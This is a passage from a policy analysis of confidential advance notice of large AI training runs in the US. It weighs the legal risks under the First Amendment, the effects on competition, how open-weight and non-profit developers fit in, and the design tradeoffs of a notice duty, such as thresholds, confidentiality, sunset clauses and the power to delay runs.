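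A ruling for the drug companies would most directly threaten public disclosure laws. It could also threaten confidential notices if the justices adopted xAI's broader view, but they would have to explain why tax returns and merger filings were different. At least one judge already favours tighter limits. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that a judge in the climate case would have blocked even the emissions reports.

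xAI's own case against AB 2013 is also before the western appeals court. The judges seemed sceptical of the company at a hearing on 18 November and cited the drug and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not ruled by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law on the grounds that large companies control what the public can learn about AI. That argument does little for a confidential notice, which would tell the public nothing.

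Restrictions on training or publishing raise different legal questions, because they stop people from doing something. Mark and Scher consider two such policies:

- **Classified research.** If the government classified AI research, it would be forbidding publication in advance. Courts presume that such prior restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.
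- **Government approval of models.** Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow this if the procedure had proper safeguards. They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that people write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions for a machine.

A developer that only has to give notice can train and publish without waiting for an answer. If officials could delay a run, developers could object to the delay as well as to the report. Requiring confidential, factual notice is therefore probably the least legally risky of these policies in the United States, though no court has ruled on such a requirement for AI training.

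### Fixed duties and secret rules

Large companies can comply with regulation more cheaply than small ones because they already employ lawyers and compliance staff. A form that is trivial for OpenAI could occupy one of a start-up's few employees for months. This could discourage competition if the threshold were low or the questions extensive. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, however, the cost of chips would be a far greater obstacle than the form.

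Rules that only some companies can read may harm competition. In August 2026, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to discuss the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The government decided not to publish the framework. According to Nolan, the public and much of the industry don't know which models it covers, what thresholds apply or who the "trusted partners" with early access are. A person familiar with the briefing said that only a handful of companies were in the room, and that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

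Smaller laboratories and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer models they regard as "government-approved". Companies that know the rules can also plan for them, which gives them an advantage over outsiders who can't tell whether their next model will qualify. The process could be expensive too. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, when a delay is most expensive, and the developer's own staff may have limited access to a model during the review.

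A published duty to notify compares well on these points because any company can multiply its model's parameters by its training tokens to see whether it must report, and the threshold is the same for everyone. Only the notices would be secret. This advantage would disappear if officials negotiated the follow-up questions privately with the largest firms and then applied them to everyone.

### Open-weight and non-profit developers

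Open-weight models appear to fall outside the American review framework. Their developers may benefit from fewer obstacles, or lose customers who want a model the government has examined. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit models at all. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that most worry the US government, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

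There is a good case for applying the same advance notification rules to open and closed models. Developers can wait until after training to decide whether to release a model's weights, so an exemption based on their plans would be easy to abuse. Early notice is also especially useful for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. Secrecy may matter less to developers who intend to publish the model, though the training run's start date and location are just as sensitive before release.

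Non-profit developers are harder to accommodate. For a group with 20 staff, 1,000 hours would be about 2.5% of total staff time, and the group might have no lawyer. But exempting all non-profits would let a company avoid notification by moving its training to a non-profit partner, and a non-profit's model could be just as dangerous as a company's. Officials could instead keep the same threshold and reduce the follow-up work, for example by accepting documents the group has already written for its funders. If a public supercomputer hosted the run, its managers could supply the compute figure from the records they use to allocate time.

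A volunteer project spread across many countries might have no one clearly responsible for sending the notice. The American definition could have covered the project as an organised group, but would not have settled who had that responsibility. A law could assign the duty to whoever coordinates the run or controls the final weights. Making every contributor liable would discourage contributions from people who knew nothing about the total size of the run.

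### Choices that reduce the costs

Lawmakers can make the duty cheaper and safer for developers, but almost every improvement takes something away from officials.

| Design choice | Cost it reduces | What officials give up |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Paperwork for universities, non-profits and start-ups | Smaller runs, including specialised biological models |
| Short form | Paperwork, loss of trade secrets, free-speech objections | Early knowledge of security and testing plans |
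| Region instead of exact site | Risk of theft or sabotage after a leak | Easy checks against satellite images and power records |
| Strict confidentiality | Loss of trade secrets | Help from journalists and researchers who might notice a missing notice |
| Limits on use | Favouritism, political pressure and military demands | Freedom to use notices for unexpected problems |
| Sunset clause | Growth into a permanent permission system | Certainty that notices will continue when they are most needed |
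| No power to delay | Fear of notice, lost time, stronger constitutional objections | A way to stop a dangerous run without using another law |

A short form probably offers the best balance between usefulness to officials and burden on developers. Officials need the expected compute, the dates and a contact to begin preparing, and they can ask for more when a particular run worries them. These follow-up questions would add some burden, so the law should limit their number and subjects. If it allowed none, officials would know that a large run was coming but not whether the developer had secured it.

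The size and dates of a training run lose most of their commercial value once the model has been on sale for a year or two. Publishing them then would let outsiders check whether officials had received the required notices. Security details would have to stay secret for longer. Some verification methods could confirm how much compute a run used without exposing the model or its data, though most are not ready for frontier training.

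A sunset clause is riskier. It would force lawmakers to review what the notices had achieved before renewing the duty, which should reassure people who fear that notification will lead to licensing. But an agency can't easily recruit specialists for a programme that may end in two years, and a short-lived duty might expire before officials had received enough notices to judge it. A five-year term would cover several generations of models. Lawmakers could also let the threshold rise during that time, so that the duty continued to apply only to the few companies training at the largest scale.

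Giving up the power to delay training runs matters least where officials have other powers over developers, as the European Commission does. In the United States, officials who could only receive notices would have to rely on persuasion, export controls or a court case. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would fill part of that gap, but developers would worry more about sending notices to a government that could halt their work. A law that combined notification with suspension would therefore need to require much stronger evidence for a suspension than a large compute figure.
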